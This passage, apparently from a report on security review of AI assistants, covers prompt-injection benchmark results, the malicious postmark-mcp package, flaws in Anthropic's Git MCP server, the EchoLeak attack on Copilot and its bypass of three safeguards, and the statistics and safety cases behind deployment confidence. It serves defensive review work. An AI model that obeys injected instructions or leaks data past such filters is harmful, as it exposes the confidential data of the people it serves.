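Developers may also know the attacks in advance. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, to help it make its models more resistant. Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, trained its Beam model partly on injection tasks from Gray Swan, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Such training is sensible, but a model trained on one supplier's attacks may do better on that supplier's test than against attackers who use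 different methods.

In OpenAI's internal test of GPT-6 Astra, the share of indirect injections that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so 0.21% succeeded. OpenAI produced those attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and used the same approach to train Astra. If the 0.21% rate applied to independent attempts elsewhere, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The measured figure on Gray Swan's attacks was 8.5%.

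### What testing is still good for

Testing can show whether one version is better than another, even when it cannot predict the rate of real attacks. This comparison is most reliable when both versions face the same attacks under the same conditions. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic also found improvements in coding, computer use and browser use. OpenAI simulated a message board containing instructions to disclose private information and take other improper actions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

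Tests also find faults while the developer can still correct them, which is the purpose of the attacker in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). A new version can be better in most respects but worse in one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, but that among the models compared as agents, it refused malicious requests from users least often. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both of those models after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get around a model's refusals.

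The company can do the same on a small scale by keeping a set of hostile messages, running them through its own host with a test mailbox, and repeating the runs whenever the model, settings or tool descriptions change. If attacks succeeded in 5 of 500 runs with the old version and 20 of 500 with the new one, the difference would be about three times its standard error, which is good evidence of a regression. If the counts were 5 and 8, chance could easily explain the difference, and the company would need more runs.

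The test should check the assistant's tool calls and the mail that leaves the test system, because a successful attack may not be visible in the reply. It should also include ordinary requests, since an assistant that refuses to read any mail would resist every injection. A few tasks with outdated, contradictory and missing documents take little work to add and cover mistakes that staff may encounter more often than attacks.

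## Incidents involving tools and systems that looked sound on review

Researchers chose the attacks and faults in the tests described so far. In 2025, researchers also found serious problems in three products already in use: a mail package on npm, Anthropic's MCP server for Git, and Microsoft's office assistant. The published accounts of the first two mention no formal security review before release, so we can only estimate what a reviewer would have found. Microsoft had built defences against the kind of attack that succeeded, so it had at least considered the danger.

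### A mail package that gained a hidden recipient

The npm package postmark-mcp was an MCP server that let an assistant send mail through Postmark, a commercial email service. A developer with no connection to Postmark copied the code of the company's own MCP server on GitHub and published it on npm under the same name. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as they should. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied outgoing messages to the developer's address.

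Published dates for the harmful change to postmark-mcp conflict. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) first dates the change to 25 September 2025, but its timeline lists version 1.0.0 on 15 September and the last version, 1.0.18, on 17 September. The Hacker News also gives 17 September for version 1.0.16. Snyk published its article on 25 September, after the package had disappeared from npm, so the opening sentence probably gives the publication date by mistake. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) gives 26 September, the day Snyk published that database entry. The harmful line therefore almost certainly dates from 17 September.

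Koi's figure of 1,500 downloads "every single week" and The Hacker News's total of 1,643 can both be right, because the package was on npm for only about ten days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* mentions 15,000 users, about 20% of them active, and 300 affected organisations. The 15,000 is probably a slip for 1,500, since 20% of 1,500 is 300. Koi also estimates that the package copied 3,000 to 15,000 messages a day, assuming that 300 organisations each sent 10 to 50, but admits that this is guesswork. None of these accounts gives a count of the messages actually stolen.

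Koi warns of tools that stay legitimate for months and then turn malicious, but by the corrected dates this one was clean for two days at most, so it isn't evidence of such a long delay. A company that reviewed it on 16 September and let it update automatically would still have approved a clean version and then received the malicious one, as Koi describes. Anyone who reviewed the current version after 17 September could have seen the harmful line, with the address in plain text, in a file of a few hundred lines.

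A reviewer would have had grounds to reject even the clean versions. Postmark states that it had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident, so a company could have learned from Postmark that the package wasn't genuine. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp v1.0.9*, the security company's report on one of the clean versions, warns that the package named no source code repository. This is a weaker sign, because plenty of harmless packages probably don't name one either.

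A check against lists of known vulnerabilities would have found nothing. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp v1.0.18* reports "No known vulnerabilities detected" for a version that the same page identifies as malware. Both statements are correct, because those lists mainly record accidental flaws in legitimate software, and the developer added the malicious line on purpose. The malware verdict came about nine days after the version appeared.

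Several of the precautions described earlier would also have failed. The code that Snyk printed shows why:

- **Hashing the tool's definition.** The mail-sending tool had no description, only short labels for its inputs, and none of them mentioned blind copies. Snyk found no other notable difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18, so the definition's hash would have stayed the same.
- **Checking the version the server reports.** The server gave hosts the version number 1.0.0 even in release 1.0.18.
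- **Reading the tool's replies.** After each message, the tool returned the visible recipient and the subject, so neither the model nor the employee could see the hidden copy.
- **Watching network connections.** The package handed the message to Postmark, and Postmark's servers delivered the copy. The laptop connected to Postmark, as anyone would expect. Snyk advises companies to block the developer's domain on their networks, but this would not have stopped the copies for the same reason. A gateway on the company's own mail system would never have handled them.

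A content hash of the package itself would have changed with the new release, and a reviewer who then compared the two versions would have seen the added line. A test message would also have exposed the hidden copy in Postmark's records, but only if sent with the ordinary mail-sending tool, because the package's second sending tool, for messages based on templates, added no hidden copy.

Koi found the change because its software flagged the new version's behaviour. After Koi contacted the developer, the package disappeared from npm, according to The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party*. Existing installations kept working and kept sending blind copies of emails.

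A reviewer of the clean code might have found a different fault. The tool downloads attachments from any web address the model supplies, without checking where the address leads. This would count as an unvalidated fetch in Kraishan's catalogue of problems. The fault is in version 1.0.18, and version 1.0.15 probably had it too, since Snyk's comparison shows no other notable change. Replacing the imitation with the genuine server would still have left a need for review, because Postmark expanded its official server from 4 tools to 24 in about a year.

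### A Git server that became more dangerous beside a file server

Git is the standard program for recording the history of a software project, and a repository is a folder whose history it records. Anthropic's mcp-server-git package gives a model tools to read, compare and change repositories. It is a reference implementation, which other developers are expected to copy.

In Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, a researcher at the security company describes reading the code simply to learn how the official servers worked. The server accepted a startup setting meant to confine it to one repository, but never compared that setting with the repository named in a request. Cyata then found two more flaws. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* lists these three and a fourth that the maintainers fixed later.

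| Flaw | What it allowed with the Git server alone | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|
| A tool could create a repository in any folder | Reading the folder's files with the other Git tools | 2025.9.25 |
| The server ignored its limit to one repository | Access to other repositories on the machine | 2025.12.18 |
| The server passed text from the model to Git unchecked | Overwriting files | 2025.12.18 |
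| A tool did not check the location of files it added | Adding files from outside the repository to its records | 2026.1.14 |

A reviewer could have found all four flaws by reading the Git server's code, without knowing which other servers a company used. Only two of the fixes date from December 2025, contrary to some news reports. The fourth flaw was still in the December release, so Cyata's close reading and the fixes that followed had not removed every flaw of this kind.

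Combining the Git server with Anthropic's Filesystem server made the consequences worse. Git reads some of its settings from files inside a repository, and the Filesystem server lets a model write files, as its users want it to. With both servers, Cyata could run its own commands on the machine, whereas the Git server alone had only let it read and overwrite files. Code editors that can write files themselves created the same danger. In each case, the attacker first needed a successful indirect prompt injection.

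TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* quotes Cyata as saying that each server "might look safe in isolation". That fairly describes the Filesystem server, but the Git server had flaws that gave a careful reader good reason to reject it on its own, and only their severity depended on combining the two servers.

The handling of Cyata's first report suggests that reviewers can easily underestimate a flaw of this kind. Cyata reported the ignored limit and the unrestricted creation of repositories on 24 June 2025. The report came back the next day marked "informative", meaning that it did not call for a fix. Cyata's second report, on 6 July, covered the overwriting of files and the execution of commands. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September. The last of Cyata's three flaws was fixed on 17 December, 176 days after the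 first report. Seeing the flaws combined may have changed Anthropic's assessment, but the second report also contained a new flaw, and the timeline does not show how much each contributed.

Severity scores don't fully establish how serious these flaws are. The Hacker News (2026) lists scores of 8.8, 8.1 and 7.1 for Cyata's three flaws under version 3 of a standard ten-point scale, and 6.5, 6.4 and 6.3 under version 4. A company that urgently repairs only flaws scored above 7 would have acted at once under version 3 and waited under version 4. Each score also covers only one flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-68143 Detail*, the US government's record of the first flaw, rates the harm to the Git server itself as none and the potential harm to other systems as high. Which systems those are depends on what else the company has connected.

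The flaws and the dangerous combination arose at different times. OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists every version before the fix as affected by the ignored limit. The combination arose on each machine when the user enabled the second server. Enabling it changed no file in either package, so neither content hashes nor a lock file would have detected the change. A company can catch this only if it reviews its existing tools again whenever it adds a new one.

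A simple test would have revealed the first flaw Cyata found. The reviewer starts the server with access to one test repository and then requests another. If the request succeeds, the limit does not work. Reviewers can test every limit in a tool's documentation this way without knowing the code. Data-flow analysis is well suited to finding the third flaw in the table.

The combination of a tool that writes files and a tool that runs Git is harder to find if a reviewer classifies tools by whether they read private data, take in outsiders' text or send data out, because these two may do none of those things. The reviewer would also have to record which tools can change settings that other tools use. A company that doubts it can do this reliably can run the servers in a sandbox with access to only one project folder, which limits the damage even from combinations nobody has thought of. TechRadar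 reported no evidence that attackers had used the three flaws Cyata found.

### An email that made Copilot disclose company data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the company's mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs worked out how an outsider could obtain internal data from it by sending one email, an attack they named EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, only ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email along with internal material. Copilot then followed the outsider's instructions in the email and put confidential data in its answer, in a form that made the employee's software send the data out when displaying the answer.

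Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could not send emails on its own, so a reviewer who examined only its tools could easily have missed how data could leave the company. The data left when an ordinary reply was displayed, and the result looked to the employee like a broken link or image.

Microsoft had at least three safeguards against prompt injection attacks: a classifier that looked for hostile instructions in incoming content, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of permitted sources for images on the page. Aim Labs got past the classifier by wording the email as if its instructions were meant for the human recipient. The filter missed some ways of writing a link, and a Microsoft service on the permitted list could forward requests to an outside address.

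Testing these safeguards separately could have made them look stronger in combination than they were. If each of the three stopped 95% of attacks independently of the others, only 0.05³ of attacks, or one in 8,000, would pass all three. That calculation assumes random attempts, whereas Aim Labs studied one safeguard at a time until it found a way around it, and each bypass then worked again in the next attempt.

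A customer could have seen part of the danger. The documentation showed that Copilot read messages from strangers as well as internal files. The list of permitted image sources was also visible, since the page sent it to the browser, and Ravia reproduces it in full. The researchers had to search at length through the products on that list to find the one service that would forward a request. Customers had no access to the code of the classifier or the link filter, and Ravia writes that, to the researchers' knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. A customer who recognised the danger could still have declined to use Copilot.

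Microsoft was better placed to find the problem before release. Its reviewers could have placed a recognisable marker in a test company's files, sent hostile emails to a test mailbox, asked Copilot everyday questions, and recorded every connection the employee's software made. Recording the connections matters most, because a reviewer who only read Copilot's answers might have dismissed the attack as a display fault. The reviewers would still have needed an email that got past all three safeguards, and writing one took Aim Labs considerable effort.

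Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outsiders' text from internal content, restricting access according to where content came from, and tightening the rules on what the page may load. One of their suggestions, marking outside text and telling the model not to obey it, still depends on the model's behaviour. A system like FIDES could enforce a firmer rule in ordinary code, but only if its designers had counted loading an image as a way of sending data.

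The dangerous design was in place before any hostile email arrived, so a reviewer could in principle have found it at any time. Microsoft began repairs in April 2025, completed them on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. The change happened to make Copilot safer, but a customer who had reviewed it in March was using a different system by June and could not have learned why until the advisory.

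exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which reproduces the advisory, states that Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw, that customers had nothing to do, and that nobody had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit. This is accurate in the sense that it worked on a commercial product, but the only known attackers were the researchers. Microsoft has also published *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, which concerns another flaw in the same product and again requires no action from customers.

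GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists two severity scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both assessors judged that the attack was easy, needed no action by the victim and could expose highly confidential data. Microsoft's score is higher because it also counts effects beyond the component under attack and a small risk that the attacker could alter data.

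### How often reviews succeed

Incident reports are a poor basis for estimating how well reviews work because they leave out most of the cases one would need to count. Suppose reviewers at one directory examine 100 harmful tools and stop 97, while reviewers at another examine 6 and stop 3. If each tool that gets through causes one public incident, both directories have three incidents, although the first stopped 97% of the harmful tools and the second only half.

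Reviewers may not know when a rejection has prevented harm. A company that rejected postmark-mcp on 16 September because Postmark had not published it would have avoided the theft of its mail, but the package did not yet contain the code that secretly copied emails. The company would have no evidence that it had prevented harm unless it later read about the incident and remembered its decision.

Harm that nobody notices is also missing from the public record. Koi could examine postmark-mcp because npm distributed the code. If the mail vendor in the office assistant's case added the same line on its own server, outside researchers could not compare the old and new versions, and the hidden copies might never be discovered. Providers can also fix flaws in hosted services without disclosing them. In its EchoLeak advisory, Microsoft explains that it published the entry for transparency, since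 customers had nothing to install.

The cases that become public are not a random sample. Security companies discovered all three problems described here, and each company sells products meant to protect against them, so it has an interest in publishing striking cases. That does not make their findings false, and Cyata's can be checked against the code. But Koi's account of months of trust and thousands of stolen messages a day went well beyond what the dates and download counts support.

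A directory could measure how often its reviewers miss faulty tools by adding tools with known faults to the review queue without telling them. If the reviewers caught 18 of 20 such tools, the estimated miss rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 32%. The directory would need many more planted tools for a precise figure, and the result would apply only to the kinds of fault it had planted.

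## How much confidence a passed review justifies

A company deciding whether to deploy an office assistant has no statistics on how often reviews succeed. It has only its own test results, which at best show that nothing went wrong during testing.

### What 300 tests without a failure show

Suppose the company gives the assistant 300 test tasks and finds no serious mistake, such as a reply with a false bank account number. If the assistant fails in a share p of tasks, and each task is independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. The company can then ask how high p could be before a clean result becomes implausible, which by convention means a chance below 5%:

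(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n review tasks without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 tasks, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At 2,000 tasks a day, that would mean 20 failures daily.

| Failures the company would accept, at 2,000 tasks a day | Failure rate | Tests needed, all without failure |
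|---|---|---|
| 20 a day | 1% | 300 |
| 1 a day | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| 1 a week | 0.007% | 42,000 |
| 1 a year | 0.00014% | 2.2 million |

In each row, the company has to test, without a failure, three times as many tasks as it wants to average per failure. If one of 300 test tasks fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and the company has to extend the test to about 470 tasks in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

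*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the "95% confidence" attached to this bound means a system with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that the assistant has a 95% chance of meeting the target. If nearly all the assistants that companies tested were bad, many of those that passed would be bad too. A scanner's pass is weaker evidence in a catalogue full of malicious tools for the same reason.

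### What the bound assumes

The 300 results apply only to the system that was tested. If the provider moves the endpoint to another model, or the mail vendor rewrites a tool, the company has no test results for the new combination. Testing has to start over even after a repair. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, so only a long run without new failures gives confidence in the repaired program. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites newer methods that carry over some confidence from the old version, but one of them assumes that the change was an improvement. A company can't assume this, because newer models sometimes resist attacks less well than their predecessors.

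The test tasks also have to resemble the real ones. Suppose the assistant fails in 5% of tasks that involve mail from strangers and never fails otherwise. If such tasks make up 2% of the test, the assistant fails in 0.1% of test tasks and has a 74% chance of completing 300 without a failure. If they make up 30% of the real work, it fails in 1.5% of real tasks, which is 30 failures a day at 2,000 tasks a day. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another.

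A failure rate averaged over random inputs does not predict how often an attacker will succeed, because an attacker can choose inputs for their effect. Suppose one phrasing in 100,000 makes the assistant forward a file. A test of 300 random phrasings has a 0.3% chance of including one that works, but an attacker who has found one can send it every time.

Independence can fail without anyone noticing. If an employee writes 30 tasks and makes ten variants of each, and the assistant treats all ten alike, the company has only 30 independent results and a bound of about 10%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao,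 2022) reports cases in which a run without failures justified less confidence than a run with a few. This can happen because a long run without failures is what one would expect if the tests all repeated the same easy case, whereas a few scattered failures suggest that the tests differed.

Finally, a test counts only the failures that its judge detects. If an automatic judge misses one failure in five, the bound for 300 tasks rises from 1% to 1.25%. If the judge reads only the assistant's replies, it will never detect a hidden copy of an email, so the test gives no bound for that kind of failure.

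### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, to an observer with no other information, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without failing. If we count tasks instead of hours, then after 300 clean tests the assistant has an even chance of completing the next 300 tasks without a failure, and a 13% chance (300/2,300) of completing a whole day's 2,000.

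In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an aircraft control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, engineers testing one copy continuously would wait an average of 1.1 million years for its first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait an average of 114 years.

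Butler and Finelli, at NASA, examined two ways around this and rejected both. One was to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement so far. In one experiment, six repairs cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. Even if that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less.

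Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that an input that makes one version fail is probably a hard one, and therefore more likely to make another fail. A company that has a second language model check the first should expect the same problem, since an email that misleads one may well mislead both.

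An office assistant doesn't have to be as reliable as an aircraft. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on the reliability that can be validated, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for tests. They also noted that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, which made doubts about the test equipment and the judging of results more important. A company could probably run 6,000 tasks. It could also run 2.2 million in parallel, but it would struggle to write that many different tasks and check the results.

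### What design evidence and past experience add

The usual reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. A reviewer who has read the code and seen similar systems work has reasons for confidence before the first test. Zhao and colleagues developed a cautious way to combine such reasons with test results. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is at most ε", and the method assumes the least favourable distribution of belief that fits this statement. When n tests produce no failures, the confidence that the failure rate is at most p becomes

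θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

where θ is the confidence before testing. Suppose the company wants to be 95% sure that the assistant fails in at most 0.1% of tasks, and its prior belief concerns a rate of 0.01%.

| Confidence before testing | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |

Confidence before testing can therefore greatly reduce the number of tests a company runs, whether or not the evidence supports it. A company that claims 90% confidence at the start when its evidence supports only 50% will stop after 830 tests, when its confidence should be 68%.

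Some parts of the system justify more prior confidence than others. The mail gateway is short, ordinary code that a reviewer can read in full, so the company can be very confident about it. No comparable evidence exists for the language model's choice of words. Zhao and colleagues make the same division in self-driving cars, where a simple subsystem that stops the car can be easier to verify than the machine learning that steers it.

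Past success adds less confidence than people tend to think. If a team has built ten assistants and all ten met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance, or 92%, of meeting its target. This assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. A proof is also limited because it covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. They concluded that combining all these kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically.

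Real use can supply the remaining evidence if the company starts small. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes this approach for self-driving cars as "confidence bootstrapping", in which operators limit exposure at first and extend it as safe operation accumulates. If ten employees together gave the assistant 100 real tasks a day for 30 days without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.1%. Those tasks would be more realistic than any the company could invent, but any failures would have real consequences.

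### A short safety case for the office assistant

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case suits the office assistant because the evidence comes in different forms: a proof for the gateway, a hash for the search package, and test results for the model.

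Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, begins by defining every term in the top claim. For the office assistant, the top claim could be:

> The office assistant is acceptably safe for answering colleagues' questions from mail and shared documents.

"The office assistant" means the system with the recorded package hash, tool descriptions, host settings, token permissions and model version. "Acceptably safe" means that the content of mail and documents reaches nobody outside the company and its mail vendor, and that the assistant gives colleagues seriously wrong information in at most 1% of tasks. The stated use excludes customers, payroll and recruitment. The claim expires after three months or when a listed part changes.

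| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools: the search package does only what its description says | Code review, content hash, full lock file, record of network connections | A changed hash; a connection that the description omits |
| Tools: the assistant can send mail only to company addresses | The gateway's code; test messages with hidden and misleading recipients | Another way to send data; automatic forwarding to a private account |
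| Tools: the mail vendor keeps messages confidential | Contract, audit report, calls from a test account | A breach; an audit report that leaves out this server |
| Model: the endpoint serves the reviewed version | Pinned version; regular comparison of its tool choices with earlier records | A retirement notice; a clear shift in those choices |
| Inputs: serious errors occur in at most 1% of tasks | 300 varied tasks without a failure; a separate set of hostile messages | Repeated errors in service; a new attack that works; a new kind of document |

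The top claim is true only if all five sub-claims are true, so strong evidence about the gateway cannot make up for weak evidence about the vendor. If the sub-claims were independent and the company were 95% sure of each, it could be only about 77% sure of all five.

Hawkins distinguishes two kinds of challenge to a claim. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log entry showing that a message reached an outside address. An undercutting challenge is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, the company may learn that the person who configured the assistant also wrote all 300 tasks. The test then no longer shows that the assistant is safe, although it may be.

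The company can answer a challenge by refuting it, changing the system, adding evidence about the quality of its existing evidence, setting a rule for how staff use the system, or monitoring for trouble. It can't refute the challenge that the vendor may change its server tomorrow, but it can reduce what the server's token permits and check the tool descriptions against their stored hashes every day. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons, assumptions and severity for each challenge, especially when the company dismisses it, so that a later reader can check whether the dismissal still makes sense.

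### Confirmation bias and the proposed remedies

Someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that better work on the safety case would have prevented the loss. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) blamed a culture of "paper safety", in which contractors wrote long documents but assumed the aircraft was safe and missed obvious risks.

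Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, argues against making safety cases the basis of regulation. In a mailing list post, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Leveson, 2014), she writes that reviewers have the same bias as authors, that no regulator can be an expert in every argument an applicant might invent, and that nobody has shown safety cases to work better than fixed rules. Civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records, relies on fixed rules. She was responding to another member's argument that people accustomed to fixed rules tend to call a system safe because they completed the required steps, without explaining why those steps were enough.

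Both points apply to the office assistant. A checklist would catch a missing sign-in check more reliably than an essay, but no existing checklist covers every combination of tools and models. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, call the point about bias credible but reject the claim that developers only ever write safety cases at the end of a project. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a safety case free of such bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

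The proposed remedies differ mainly in who looks for faults, and when:

- Haddon-Cave's inquiry recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". Feakins and colleagues note that industry authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, have reviewed and rejected risk cases as a method.
- Hawkins has developers look for challenges at every step, while they can still change the design, and adds an independent review later. But the developers still choose which challenges are significant.
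- Outsiders can write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows what outside review can achieve. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers praised the clarity of the argument but found that it did not define "severe harm" or establish how long the conclusion would hold. The argument also didn't make clear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, so nobody could tell whether the conclusion applied to a system like the office assistant. One premise, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, had little more than a short paragraph supporting it. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which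 crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any concealment.

That review took about four person-months, far more than most companies would spend reviewing an office assistant. A smaller version would give a colleague who had no part in choosing the assistant two days to write the case against it.

### What a SOC 2 report attests

The company's evidence about its mail vendor will probably include a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the vendor's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The opinion has a scope and a date, and it is not a certificate, although people often call it one. The criteria always include security, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional.

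A Type 1 report covers whether the vendor had suitably designed controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months. If that period ended on 30 June, the report provides no evidence about the vendor's controls on 5 October. Vendors often issue a letter to cover the time since the period ended, but the letter is their own statement, not the accountant's.

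The vendor also writes the description of the system that the accountant examines. A company should check whether the description covers the MCP server or only the vendor's older mail product, and whether it leaves out subcontractors such as a hosting company. The report lists any controls that failed the accountant's tests and the duties the customer must perform, such as removing former employees' accounts.

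Accountants usually test samples. Suppose the vendor made 400 code changes in the period, and the accountant checked 25 and found that a second person had approved each one. By the same reasoning as with the test tasks, the vendor could still have skipped approval for about 11% of the changes. Approval also doesn't show that the code was right. A SOC 2 report is useful evidence that the vendor runs its business with some care, but the audit doesn't normally test whether tool descriptions match the code or whether a model follows instructions in hostile emails. Littlewood and Strigini similarly complained in 2011 that following the good practice in software standards does not guarantee a reliable system, and that the industry had collected little evidence of how much it helps.

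### How rules treat changes after approval

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider puts a high-risk AI system on the market or into service. An assistant that answers colleagues' mail would probably not count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants would. This requirement now applies from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery.

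Under the Act, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a related idea for medical software that contains AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, describing the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their risks.

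| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | FDA, with an authorised change plan |
|---|---|---|
| Change within the plan | No new assessment | No new application, if the manufacturer follows the plan |
| Change outside the plan | New assessment if it affects compliance or the intended purpose | New application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or changes the intended use in a major way |
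| Duties after release | Monitor the system throughout its life; report serious incidents | Follow the plan's tests; report serious injuries and certain malfunctions |

Both rules reward developers for predicting changes, which is harder when other companies make the changes. A hospital software maker can plan to retrain its own model, but the company with the office assistant cannot predict how the mail vendor will rewrite its server, and may not find out when it does. Hostile emails fall outside both definitions because they change only the system's inputs. Only monitoring can catch their effects, and the EU rules make monitoring a separate duty for similar reasons.

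A company can use the FDA's method even if no law requires it. Its plan might let an administrator install a new lock file once the saved tests pass, but require the 300 tasks and the hostile messages to be run again for a new model version. A new tool, or wider permissions for an existing one, would need a full review. If the plan didn't cover a change, the assistant would lose access to mail until someone had looked at the change.

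### Why review is worthwhile despite its limits

These limits do not affect the simplest benefit of review, which is removing errors that are easy to find. A single request outside the permitted repository would have shown that Anthropic's Git server ignored this limit. Pattern matching finds unpinned dependencies with few false alarms. Attackers can find such errors as easily as reviewers can, so it makes sense to remove them first, even though doing so reveals little about the errors that remain. Leveson's preference for fixed rules suits these checks well.

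Reviewers can also reduce permissions, which helps even when nobody can estimate the failure rate. Suppose the mail token gives access to an employee's 50,000 messages, and a reviewer replaces it with one for a shared mailbox of 2,000. A successful attack can then expose only 4% as many messages, regardless of the model or the attacker's skill. Expected damage is the number of failures, which testing can roughly limit, multiplied by the damage from each, which a reviewer can often reduce in an afternoon.

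A review also settles who signs the result, who receives the vendor's notices and who has the authority to switch the assistant off. A fast response can matter a great deal. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites the trading company Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software deployment sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes. The review's record of installed packages also helps a company respond quickly. When news of postmark-mcp broke, a company with such a record could have found out within minutes whether it was affected.

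The most serious objection is that a passed review may encourage a company to take more risk. If a review halves the rate of successful attacks, but the company then connects three times as much data, the expected loss rises by half. The company can guard against this by including the system's permissions in the approval, so that connecting another mailbox requires new approval from the person who signed off.
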